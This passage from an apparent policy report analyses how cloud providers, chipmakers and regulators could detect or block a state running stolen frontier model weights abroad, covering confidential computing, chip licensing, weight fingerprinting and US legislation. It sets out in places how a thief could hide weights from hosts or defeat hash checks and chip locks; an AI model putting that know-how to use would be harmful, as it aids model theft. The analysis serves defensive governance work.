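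Pooled reports could do more against inference if they matched customers instead of adding up operations. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends monitoring below the threshold as well as above it, because customers may split their jobs and because an adversary could send many small jobs to foreign clouds to free its own chips for training. Freeing those chips is one thing a state would gain by running a stolen model abroad.

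Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. This could ease providers' reluctance to exchange customer data, though antitrust law may still limit what they can share. The technique would expose a company that rented one server from each of six providers under its own name, or under six names with the same declared owner. It would not link six front companies with different declared owners unless the providers also pooled the kinds of indicators that the US advisory on distillation recommends sharing.

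## Confidential computing and what a cloud provider can still see

The owner of a server can ordinarily read everything on it. A customer's programs run on top of a hypervisor, the software that divides one server into several virtual machines, and whoever controls the hypervisor can copy the memory of any of those machines. Confidential computing is a group of hardware features in the processor and the GPU that keep the customer's code, data and model weights unreadable to the server's owner, even while the chips are working on them. Several methods for recognising a stolen model depend on looking inside the customer's server, so they fail if the customer uses these features.

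### How the weights reach the chip

Both the main processor and the GPU have to support confidential computing. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) lists the requirements for an H100 server, which include a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP (features that protect a virtual machine from the hypervisor) and a hypervisor that works with them. Suppose a customer has uploaded an encrypted file of weights. The server then starts up in six steps:

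1. The provider's hypervisor launches a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and records a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the software it loaded.
2. The GPU boots in confidential mode. It runs only firmware that carries Nvidia's digital signature, and it blocks the rest of the server from reading its memory.
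3. Nvidia's driver, inside the virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. Both sides use the secret to make the keys that encrypt traffic between them.
4. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings, and the processor signs one on the virtual machine. These signed reports are called attestation.
5. A verifier that the customer trusts compares the reports with lists of known good values. If they match, a program called a key broker sends the virtual machine the key to the weights.
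6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own protected memory.

A verifier can trust the GPU's signature because Nvidia burns a private key into each chip at the factory and never exposes it to software. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay later requests.

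Nvidia has published few technical details, so in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed the process on an H100 by intercepting messages between the driver and the chip. They also tested the barrier in step 2 by reading all 16 megabytes of the GPU's control registers from the host, as a hostile provider might. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero, but another 1,042 still returned values. Gu and colleagues want Nvidia to explain what those registers do.

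The weights are not encrypted inside the GPU's own memory, because the chip has to calculate with them. A firewall keeps the host out instead. The GPU therefore does not have to decrypt the weights every time it reads them, which is one reason the technology slows it down so little.

The customer chooses the verifier and the key broker, so a hospital can keep patient data from its cloud provider. A government with a stolen model could likewise keep the key broker at home and rent a server abroad, and the server's owner would only ever hold an encrypted file.

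### From one protected chip to a whole rack

Early versions of confidential computing on GPUs could not protect a very large model well, because a single H100 has only a fraction of the memory that a model the size of Mistral Large 4 needs. Nvidia later added a mode that protects eight H100s or H200s together, but left the links between them unencrypted for speed.

The Blackwell generation encrypts these links and supports up to eight GPUs in one confidential machine. Yin and Wang tested this in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) on a B300 server, where the provider can assign a customer one, two, four or eight GPUs. They ran computing jobs on two-GPU groups, but a fault in the host's software stopped them from running jobs on all eight.

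Nvidia's current generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the NVL72 system, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. The system has since gone into production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. A model with five trillion parameters, which at 8 bits is too big for any eight-GPU server, could therefore run on one confidential system. In June, an Nvidia talk at CC Summit (2026) described attesting so many parts at once as a challenge.

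### How much speed it costs

Two studies by organisations that do not sell confidential computing measured moderate slowdowns on a single H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), from ETH Zurich, found that the GPU produced 4 to 8 percent fewer tokens per second. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from Mozilla's Anonym, tested an H100 rented from Google Cloud, which ran 15 and 17.5 percent slower than normal. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides by the slower, confidential speed.

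The other results come from two companies that sell confidential computing and so have a commercial interest in the findings. Yin and Wang work for Phala. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who wrote *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, work for Confidential.ai.

| Source | Hardware | Parameters in the model | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | 7 billion | 4–8% |
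| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7 billion and 30 billion | 15% and 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | 26–35 billion | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | 229 billion | About 1.5% or 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | 397 billion | 1.0–7.5% |

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in software. Yin and Wang found that a B300 does its arithmetic at 99.8 percent of normal speed in confidential mode, so the loss comes from traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 extra microseconds each time the processor sends work to the GPU. Software that sends 185 small pieces of work per token therefore loses more than two milliseconds per token, but bundling them removes almost all of that loss. Asad and Grunseid's own figures come from well-tuned software, and they found losses of 30 to 40 percent with the standard versions. Yin and Wang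 recovered 57 percent of the loss on one model by changing one scheduling setting.

Longer inputs also reduce the penalty, because the GPU spends more time calculating between exchanges of data. When Asad and Grunseid ran a 397-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, the penalty was 11 percent with 4,000-token inputs and 2 percent with 32,000-token inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend on an H200.

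The intelligence unit of fifty analysts could easily accept even the largest loss in the table. If each agent wrote 22 tokens a second instead of 30, a 100,000-token task would take an hour and a quarter instead of just under an hour. Confidential mode also reserves about 700 MB of memory on each B200, or 5.6 GB per server, which is less than one agent needs for its conversation. The unit would still need six servers.

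Loading the model slows down more, because all the weights have to pass through the slow encrypted channel. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gigabyte model with the standard software and 8.4 seconds with their own. A customer who runs the same model for weeks faces this delay only at the start.

### Which clouds offer it

Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure both rent out confidential virtual machines with H100s. Wang and colleagues explain that Google's version comes with a single H100, which is enough for a small company's private chatbot but far too little for a frontier model. Microsoft's original version, launched in 2024, has the same limit.

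Larger configurations come from specialists such as Phala, or from providers that set up Nvidia's newer systems for a particular customer. Nvidia markets "Confidential Bare-Metal", which lets an AI developer run and verify a dedicated system itself without having to trust the company that owns the building. Confidential servers big enough for a frontier model are therefore technically available, but harder to rent anonymously than an ordinary eight-GPU server. That could change quickly, since every B200 and B300 already has the necessary hardware.

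### What the provider still sees

Confidential computing hides the contents of the customer's machine. The provider can still observe:

- **The account:** the customer's declared name and owners, its payments, and the network addresses it connects from.
- **The chips:** how many the customer rents and for how long. On a B300 server, the provider also assigns the group of GPUs, so it knows the largest model that could fit.
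- **Power:** Asad and Grunseid measured 545 watts on a B200 in confidential mode and 577 in normal mode with 16 requests at a time, and 712 against 728 watts with 64. An outside power meter would be about as informative as before.
- **Network traffic:** encryption hides the text but not how much of it there is or when it moves.
- **Some of the traffic inside the server:** the contents are encrypted, but part of the surrounding information is not.
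- **Physical signals:** for example, the magnetic field around a power cable, if somebody installs a sensor.

Gu and colleagues examined the traffic inside the server in most detail. They decoded 1,588 types of command that pass between Nvidia's driver and one of the GPU's control processors. The contents were encrypted, but most of the labels were readable, so a hostile host could tell when the driver was issuing commands. It could also estimate the size of some transfers from how long they took. Gu and colleagues reported these weaknesses to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the labels too. Nothing in the study suggests that the leaks are enough to identify a language model.

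### What this means for recognising a stolen model

A provider can no longer check the customer's files against a developer's fingerprint or compare the statistics of the weights. Spot checks with detailed chip counters would probably fail too, since Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's profiling tools turn off GPU tracing in confidential mode to prevent leaks. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe would still work, but it cannot tell one model from another.

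A provider can still see the size of an upload. Encryption barely changes the length of a file, so a provider that knew the exact size of a stolen weights file could look for an upload of the same length. But the developer would have to share that size with many providers, and the match would fail if someone compressed the model before uploading it.

Confidential computing makes little difference to routine detection, because providers almost never open customers' files anyway, but it hinders investigations more. Without it, police who suspect a particular tenant can get a court order and have the provider copy the server's memory, which would contain the weights. With it, the provider can hand over only encrypted data, and the key may be in another country. The provider can still turn the machine off, because confidential computing does not guarantee that a service stays available, but nobody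 would learn for certain what had been running.

The ownership checks in the November 2026 rule do not require seeing the customer's data, so they work as well as before. The exemption for recommender systems is easier to abuse, because a provider could no longer look inside the server to check the customer's claim.

### The case for letting everyone use it

AI developers want confidential computing because they increasingly run their models on other companies' servers, where a dishonest engineer could otherwise copy the weights from memory. Nvidia says SpaceXAI and Dell already use its version to protect SpaceXAI's weights on servers at customers' own premises. Apple uses Nvidia's chips in the protected servers that answer some requests from its phones.

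Wider use of confidential computing might therefore prevent some thefts. But an intruder who steals an employee's password, as happened at Fireworks AI, may still be able to log in as the customer and get the data in readable form. Confidential computing also does not protect copies of the weights that a developer keeps on ordinary machines for research.

The counterargument is that a thief gets the same protection against the host, and against any police force that can compel the host. Attestation proves that a chip is genuine and runs the expected software, but not that the customer has a right to the model file.

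Removing confidential computing for everyone would probably help thieves more than it hurt them. A developer that serves millions of users needs a lot of rented capacity, and without it would have few alternatives to trusting its hosts. A state with a stolen model needs perhaps six servers, and could look for a friendly host or use chips at home. The case for restrictions is stronger for small, unknown customers, who have less need to protect expensive weights from their provider.

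### Whom a thief would still have to trust

Confidential computing would make an unfamiliar host less dangerous. By the earlier estimate, a unit renting on a peer-to-peer marketplace has a roughly even chance that a host will search its files within a year. On a confidential server, the host would not be able to read those files.

A host that works for an intelligence service is a different problem, because it has physical access to the machine and plenty of time. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD's protected processors. Both companies said their products were not designed to prevent such attacks. Nvidia's design is also not meant to stop attackers who open up the chip to read its memory, although Gu and colleagues expect that this would be difficult and would often destroy the chip.

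Attestation does not solve this, because the report describes the chip and its software but not the room the server is in. A customer in Moscow could confirm that it was connected to a genuine B300 without knowing who had physical access to it.

Larger systems require more trust in the host. Yin and Wang point out that the host controls the switches connecting the GPUs on a B300 server, and that the customer cannot attest the software that programs them. Mistakes can also weaken the protection. Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine, and do not claim that their setup was fully secure.

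A foreign intelligence service would also have to trust Nvidia and either Intel or AMD, all American companies, because they sign the firmware and certify the keys that the protection depends on. According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier also contacts Nvidia's servers to check that the GPU's certificates are still valid. Nvidia could therefore, in principle, learn which GPU somebody was about to use and the address the request came from. This is a significant weakness for a state that already fears foreign observation.

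### Offering it only to verified customers

Providers could restrict confidential GPU servers to customers whose ownership they have checked thoroughly, even if the customer wants only a few chips. This would cover the six-server tenant, which the November rule's threshold does not.

Checking only the customers who want eight-GPU confidential servers would also take less work than checking every small customer. In the earlier example, a provider with 2,000 small customers had about 60 false alarms to investigate. If only 100 of those customers wanted such servers, it would have about three, and an employee could investigate them in just over a week instead of about six months.

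The main benefit of limiting confidential computing to customers who pass an ownership check is that it forces a thief to accept either closer screening or a greater risk of discovery. A thief could avoid the check by renting an ordinary server, but the host could then read the weights. A well-prepared front company might still pass the screening and get the protection, so the policy's effectiveness depends on the quality of the ownership check.

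The restriction would be harder to defend if confidential computing became the normal way to run AI. Nvidia advertises that many customers can use it without changing their applications, and a hospital should not need special permission to encrypt patient records. Providers could limit the check to systems with enough GPU memory for a frontier model and leave single-GPU services open to everyone.

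Enforcing a restriction on confidential computing depends on who controls the host. A provider that runs the hypervisor decides which virtual machines get the protection. On a dedicated server, the customer may run the hypervisor, so the provider would have to apply the restriction to the whole rental. Nvidia could revoke a GPU's certificates, but they identify the chip, not the customer, so revoking them would also harm the next honest tenant. Chinese cloud companies abroad have no obvious reason to adopt the restriction.

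### Requiring the software to declare its model

A provider could also use attestation to check which model a customer is running. It could allow a confidential machine to keep running only if the machine produced a signed report containing the hash of the model it had loaded. The provider would not see the weights or the customer's data.

Ordinary attestation does not contain this information in a useful form. Chrapek and colleagues note that TDX protects the entire virtual machine, including its operating system. The hash in step 1 therefore covers whatever software the customer chose to install, and a provider can't tell from an unfamiliar hash what that software does. Customers would have to use a standard loading program that hashes the weights and prevents other programs from loading a different model later. Companies that rent GPUs to run their own experimental code would find this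 restrictive.

An unfamiliar weights hash is also ambiguous, because it could belong to a compressed copy of a stolen model or to a legitimate company's private adaptation of an open one. Unless the provider refuses every model missing from an approved list, which is a separate proposal, the declaration mostly creates a record for later investigation.

A more promising version would make the comparison inside the protected machine. The developer would send in an encrypted description of its model, a standard program would compare it with the customer's weights, and the provider would receive only the result. The developer and the customer would not reveal their weights to each other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that such hardware could let auditors evaluate a model without direct access to its weights. Matching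 stolen weights would be a new use of the idea, and the disputed match between Pangu and Qwen shows that the comparison method would need more work first.

Attested software could also make test questions more useful, because a signed record from the program that loads the model could prove that the same model answers the questions and does the rest of the customer's work.

O'Gara and colleagues consider physical tampering an unsolved problem for reports of this kind, because the owner of the chips is often the suspect. Here the suspect is a remote tenant who cannot touch the hardware, so an honest provider would have a much easier task. A host that is helping the thief could skip the requirement.

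## Chips that run only approved models

A host that is helping the thief could skip any check, so several researchers have proposed building the control into the chip, where it would apply no matter who owned the server. Nobody sells a chip that runs only approved models, and nobody appears to have published a working prototype. The evidence is mostly engineering proposals, which give a fair idea of the parts needed and what they might cost, but not of how well they would withstand an owner determined to get around them.

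### Four different controls

Proposals for "chip security" mix up four controls, and only the last would stop a stolen model from loading.

| Control | What it establishes | Effect on a stolen model in a rented server |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | The chip is roughly where its owner claims | None, because the chip never moves |
| Chip licensing | A regulator has allowed the chip to run for a while | None until the regulator stops renewing the licence |
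| Workload attestation | The chip did a particular job | Leaves a record that investigators could check later |
| Weight licensing | The chip loads only approved weights | Stops it, if the check works |

### Proving where a chip is

O'Gara and colleagues describe a way to locate a chip over the internet. A server at a known address sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could answer a server in Singapore in that time, but the round trip from Shanghai takes at least 38 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so the method is hard to fool unless somebody extracts the private key.

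Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate that *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) attributes to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or Shanghai, so the checks could expose a good deal of smuggling, but they do nothing about remote use.

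### Licensing a chip to run

Much of this work began with two January 2024 reports, *Secure, Governable Chips* by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Kulp and colleagues at RAND. Both proposed offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless its owner keeps supplying signed permits from a regulator.

Kulp and colleagues also suggested selling chips in "fixed sets" with fast links inside each set and very slow links to the outside, so that nobody could join many sets together to train a large model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a 128-chip set and lists as an advantage that it could still run inference efficiently. Such a set has nearly three times as many chips as the unit of fifty analysts would need.

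*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how to add offline licensing to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software a device runs when it starts. Each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the number is higher than any it has already used, and subtracts cycles from the allowance as it runs. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it gets another licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about six days.

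The chip has to record which licences it has used, or its owner could reuse the same one forever. Petrie suggests recording them in spare memory that can be written only once, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. With 100 bits and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the check into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks would each control an essential piece of arithmetic or data routing. A block would generate a random number, the regulator would sign it, and the block would enable its piece of the chip for a limited number of operations. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 percent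 of an H100. The estimate relies on published circuit designs, and Petrie did not build a block.

Neither design checks the weights, so a licensed chip would run a stolen model like any other. Licensing could still help after an investigation. BIS can't remove American chips that a Chinese cloud company installed in Malaysia years ago, but if those chips needed licences, a regulator could shut them down within days or weeks by not renewing the licences.

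### Proving what a chip ran

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious device called a flexHEG. The manufacturer would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor", which would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read the data passing in and out. The guarantee processor would issue signed receipts for what data the chip processed and how. It could also combine receipts from many chips into a single claim, for example that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the training.

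The report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues is conceptual and includes no experiments. They are confident that some version of flexHEGs is feasible, but they call their descriptions of particular uses rough sketches. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise describes flexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules".

Software can already do a little of this. Petrie and Aarne (2025) report in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are using the security features of existing processors to produce credible records of how a model was trained.

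Receipts could also expose an unreported job. If a data center's receipts add up to everything its chips could have done, the chips had no time for secret work. This would be a good check for a large training run, but detecting the analysts would require very precise accounts, because their 48 chips are only about half a percent of a data center with 10,000.

A tenant running a stolen model would also get a valid receipt. The receipt would be useful only if it identified the weights and investigators later had something to compare it with.

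### Refusing weights that nobody has approved

No published design appears to set out a complete check on weights, but the flexHEG proposal contains most of the parts. It could work in four steps:

1. The model's owner calculates a cryptographic hash of the weights file, which serves as the model's fingerprint.
2. A licensor signs the fingerprint with a private key, along with any conditions, such as which chips may run the model and until when.
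3. When a customer loads a model, the guarantee processor calculates the fingerprint again from the weights that arrive. It uses the licensor's public key to check the signature, and blocks the chip if the check fails.
4. The guarantee processor adds the fingerprint, the time and the chip's ID to a signed record, which an outside verifier can inspect.

Each chip in an eight-GPU server holds only part of a large model, so the licensor would have to sign fingerprints of the parts as well. The guarantee processor would also need a way to identify which numbers are weights, because a language model and a weather simulation are both large blocks of numbers in memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that whoever loads a job should declare whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights will be. Inspectors or software could then check whether the code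 and the movement of data match the declaration.

The hash causes the main difficulty, which a toy model can illustrate. The model has four weights, and its output is their sum. To compute the model's fingerprint, the hash drops the decimal points from the weights and starts with the first one. It then multiplies by 31, adds the next weight and keeps the remainder after dividing by 9,973, repeating these steps until it has used every weight.

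| Copy | Weights | Output | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8137, 0.2541, 0.0962, 0.4409 | 1.6049 | 8457 |
| Trained slightly further | 0.8137, 0.2541, 0.0963, 0.4409 | 1.6050 | 8488 |
| Compressed to 4 bits | 0.8125, 0.2500, 0.1250, 0.4375 | 1.6250 | 9405 |

All three copies give nearly the same output, but none of the fingerprints match. With a real hash such as SHA-256, changing one bit of a terabyte file changes about half of the fingerprint's 256 bits, so you can't tell from the fingerprints that two files are almost identical.

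### Block-lists and allow-lists

A licensor could keep a blocklist of models that chips must not run. Developers could add fingerprints of their closed models before any theft, since a fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights. This would be cheap and would hardly affect honest customers, but it would stop only exact copies, not compressed ones.

With an allow-list, a chip runs only models that the licensor has approved. This would block a stolen model, even a compressed copy, but it would also block a start-up's new model or a hospital's private adaptation of an open model.

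Publishers of open-weight models could register them easily, since anybody can download the file and confirm the fingerprint. Private models would be much harder to register. If a provider had 2,000 small customers and each changed its weights once a week, the licensor would have to sign more than 100,000 fingerprints a year. Software would have to do nearly all the signing, and it would need a way to tell a start-up's own model from an altered copy of a stolen one. Otherwise, the allow-list would burden honest customers and still let the thief's model run.

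One possible answer is to check a model's history. In the flexHEG design, receipts can be used to trace a set of weights back through every stage of training to the random numbers it began with. A start-up could use them to show that it had made its model by further training an approved open model, and software could then sign the new model automatically. An altered copy of a stolen model would have no such history. But no existing model has such receipts, so the licensor would have to decide case by case which of today's private models to accept as starting points.

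The licensor could also exempt small models, which would leave most customers unaffected. A limit based on the number of parameters would be safer than one based on file size. For example, a 500 GB limit would cover the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 but miss the 2-bit version, which takes up 378 GB.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues also propose locking the model to the chips. A flexHEG would encrypt the weights before they left it, so that only specified other flexHEGs could decrypt them. A thief who copied the encrypted file could not run it on any chip, including old chips and Chinese ones. This seems the more promising half of the proposal for stopping thieves, because it doesn't depend on the thief's hardware having special features. But like confidential computing, it would not protect unencrypted copies that a developer keeps for research.

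### What Fleet Intelligence does

The closest tool in use to such chips is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia first presented as optional software. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as Tencent reportedly leased from Oracle alone.

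According to Nvidia, an open-source program on each server collects readings such as power use, temperature and errors, and sends them to a service Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, it also obtains a signed report from the GPU, the same kind of attestation that confidential computing uses, and checks daily that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. The H100 and H200 get the monitoring without the attestation.

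Nvidia markets the tool as a way to verify where chips are. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or how it will check locations in audits.

The program can't change a GPU's settings, so it could not stop a job even if Nvidia knew what the job was. Nvidia does not describe any check on which model is running. The program's readings resemble those used by the training detectors, which can't identify a stolen model either. As reported, the requirement applies only to neoclouds, so it seems to leave out Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba.

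### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the department one year after enactment to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

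The mechanism can be outside the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as the options. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be unannounced, so an operator might have time to prepare.

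The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's account of an MIT Technology Review report. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia's decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign neoclouds makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible.

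By 11 November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach all three to the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released the package's text or voted on it, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

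The Chip Security Act covers diverted hardware, so it would not affect a stolen model on a chip that has not been diverted. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, is more relevant because it includes provisions against Chinese AI companies remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers. If it becomes law, it could give the November rule a firmer legal basis even if the Remote Access Security Act lapses in January. Martin reports that Nvidia has asked Congress to authorise the rule.

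### Chips already in use

New hardware features do not affect chips that companies have already installed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building flexHEG hardware into all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started now, the process would end between 2030 and 2034. Stopping thieves from running stolen models would take longer, because inference does not require the newest chips.

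A firmware update is quicker. Judging by Nvidia's public documentation, Petrie thinks the H100 probably already has the necessary security features. He thinks a first version of offline licensing might take about three months to develop. Governments could make the update a condition of buying more chips, and Nvidia could make it a condition of the warranty. As with the November rule's deadline, neither condition would put much pressure on an operator that can't buy more American chips.

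Engineers could also add a guarantee processor to existing servers, for example by replacing the network card. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Someone would then have to install it in every server, and a government helping to hide a stolen model would not allow that.

### Tampering by the owner

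Tampering is mainly a concern when the server's owner is helping the thief. The flexHEG enclosure would wipe its keys if someone tried to open it, and could be set to destroy the chip as well. Nobody has tested whether a state with a good laboratory could get past this.

These designs are meant to make tampering too expensive to repeat thousands of times. Petrie's off-switch is supposed to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. If defeating the lock cost $100,000 per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $1 billion, but unlocking 48 would cost $4.8 million, roughly the cost of renting 48 B300s for a year and a half. Someone who needs chips only for inference may therefore be able to afford to break a lock that works well against an illegal training cluster.

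Software protections are weaker still. Petrie and Aarne note that physical attacks can sometimes get altered firmware past a chip's start-up checks. They would accept a tamper-evident enclosure if the aim were only to verify past use, but inspectors would then have to visit the chips to check for tampering.

### Who holds the signing keys

Anyone who stole the licensor's private key could approve any model. Losing the key would be almost as bad, because chips that needed regular licences would permanently stop working. Petrie suggests keeping several encrypted backups in different places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group.

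Agreeing on who those regulators should be is harder. Petrie thinks chip makers could distribute the licences but should not decide which models to approve, because they have a commercial interest in keeping customers happy. An American agency would be the obvious choice for enforcing export controls, but a hospital in Jakarta would then need US permission to run its models. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest that a group of states could control the rules. If approval required two-thirds of the group, no member could license a stolen model alone, but a minority of more than a third could block a rival country's legitimate model.

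Chip licences control only who may use the chips. Weight licences would also let the key holders decide which models people may use, and they could block models that a government dislikes for political reasons. This is a serious argument for limiting any such scheme to very large models and to a narrow purpose, such as keeping stolen weights from running.

### Privacy and rival suppliers

A record of which models each customer runs would be sensitive, even though a fingerprint does not reveal the weights. Anyone with the record could match a public model's fingerprint to its name and learn, for example, that a law firm had switched to a Chinese model. The flexHEG design reduces this problem by keeping the details on the device and reporting only that the chip has followed the rules. But Petrie, Aarne and colleagues concede that early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections,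 and therefore a register of who owns each chip and where it is.

Buyers may also dislike having a foreign lock in their hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and the company replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. Customers with a real choice of supplier might prefer one that can still say its chips have no kill switches.

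Many buyers now seem willing to accept some monitoring to get chips. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would install Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval, though he worried that the new rules would slow business with honest buyers. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable hardware controls could also let the United States sell chips to more countries, which would give sellers and buyers a reason to adopt the controls.

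A state that wants to run a stolen model gains nothing from that bargain. Huawei has no reason to build an American lock into its Ascend chips, and 32 Ascend 910Cs would be enough to serve the fifty analysts.

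## Why a state might avoid foreign servers

If 32 Ascend chips at home could serve the fifty analysts, a Chinese agency would need a good reason to send a stolen model abroad. The best evidence for what it would choose is the risk it would face and how states and companies have handled other secrets on foreign machines.

### What a thief could lose

Any foreign host might copy or expose the weights, but an intelligence service might worry more about its queries. An AI agent looking for a way into a foreign ministry has the ministry's name, a map of its network and any stolen passwords in its working memory. The analysts' 200 agents would write about 2 GB of text a day, or roughly 760 GB a year, which is less than the size of Mistral Large 4's 8-bit weights. Anyone who could read the servers could keep all of that text.

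A rival intelligence service that found a stolen model on a foreign server would probably keep quiet and read what passed through it, as the FBI did with Anom's encrypted phones. The thief might not find out for years, so the lack of public cases gives a cautious agency little reassurance.

Confidential computing would hide most of this from the host, but somebody could still record the encrypted traffic and try to decrypt it later. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though Daily Sabah reports that a joint statement with other officials described the risk as not immediate and widespread. The risk of later decryption matters most to an agency that must keep its secrets for decades.

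A developer may never notice that somebody copied its weights, but the discovery of a working copy on a server in Johor would also give it strong evidence of the theft. Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, the president must sanction foreigners responsible for significant theft of American trade secrets.

It is less clear how much harm an accusation does in practice. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the American agencies, six Chinese companies copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. At least some European neoclouds had kept talking to Moonshot after the White House made a similar accusation in July, and the November listing of Alibaba's subsidiary Apex concerned chips, not distillation. Stealing weights would be more serious, but the record so far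 would not deter an intelligence service that expects accusations anyway.

### What US agencies can demand from a provider

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let the US government compel American companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners outside the country. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains that the government did not need a separate court order for each target. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) puts the number of targets at hundreds of thousands a year.

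Under the US Code, published on GovInfo, the companies that have to help include any provider of a "remote computing service", meaning storage or processing offered to the public over a network. Renting out servers fits that description. In April 2024, Congress added a broader category that covers other service providers with access to equipment that may carry or store communications. The New York Times reported that Congress did this because a court had ruled that a data center company fell outside the older definition.

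A Chinese intelligence officer who logs in to an American cloud from Beijing is the kind of person Section 702 was meant for. But the agencies have to choose a target before they can collect anything, so a provider's duty to help would not uncover an officer or front company that nobody already suspected.

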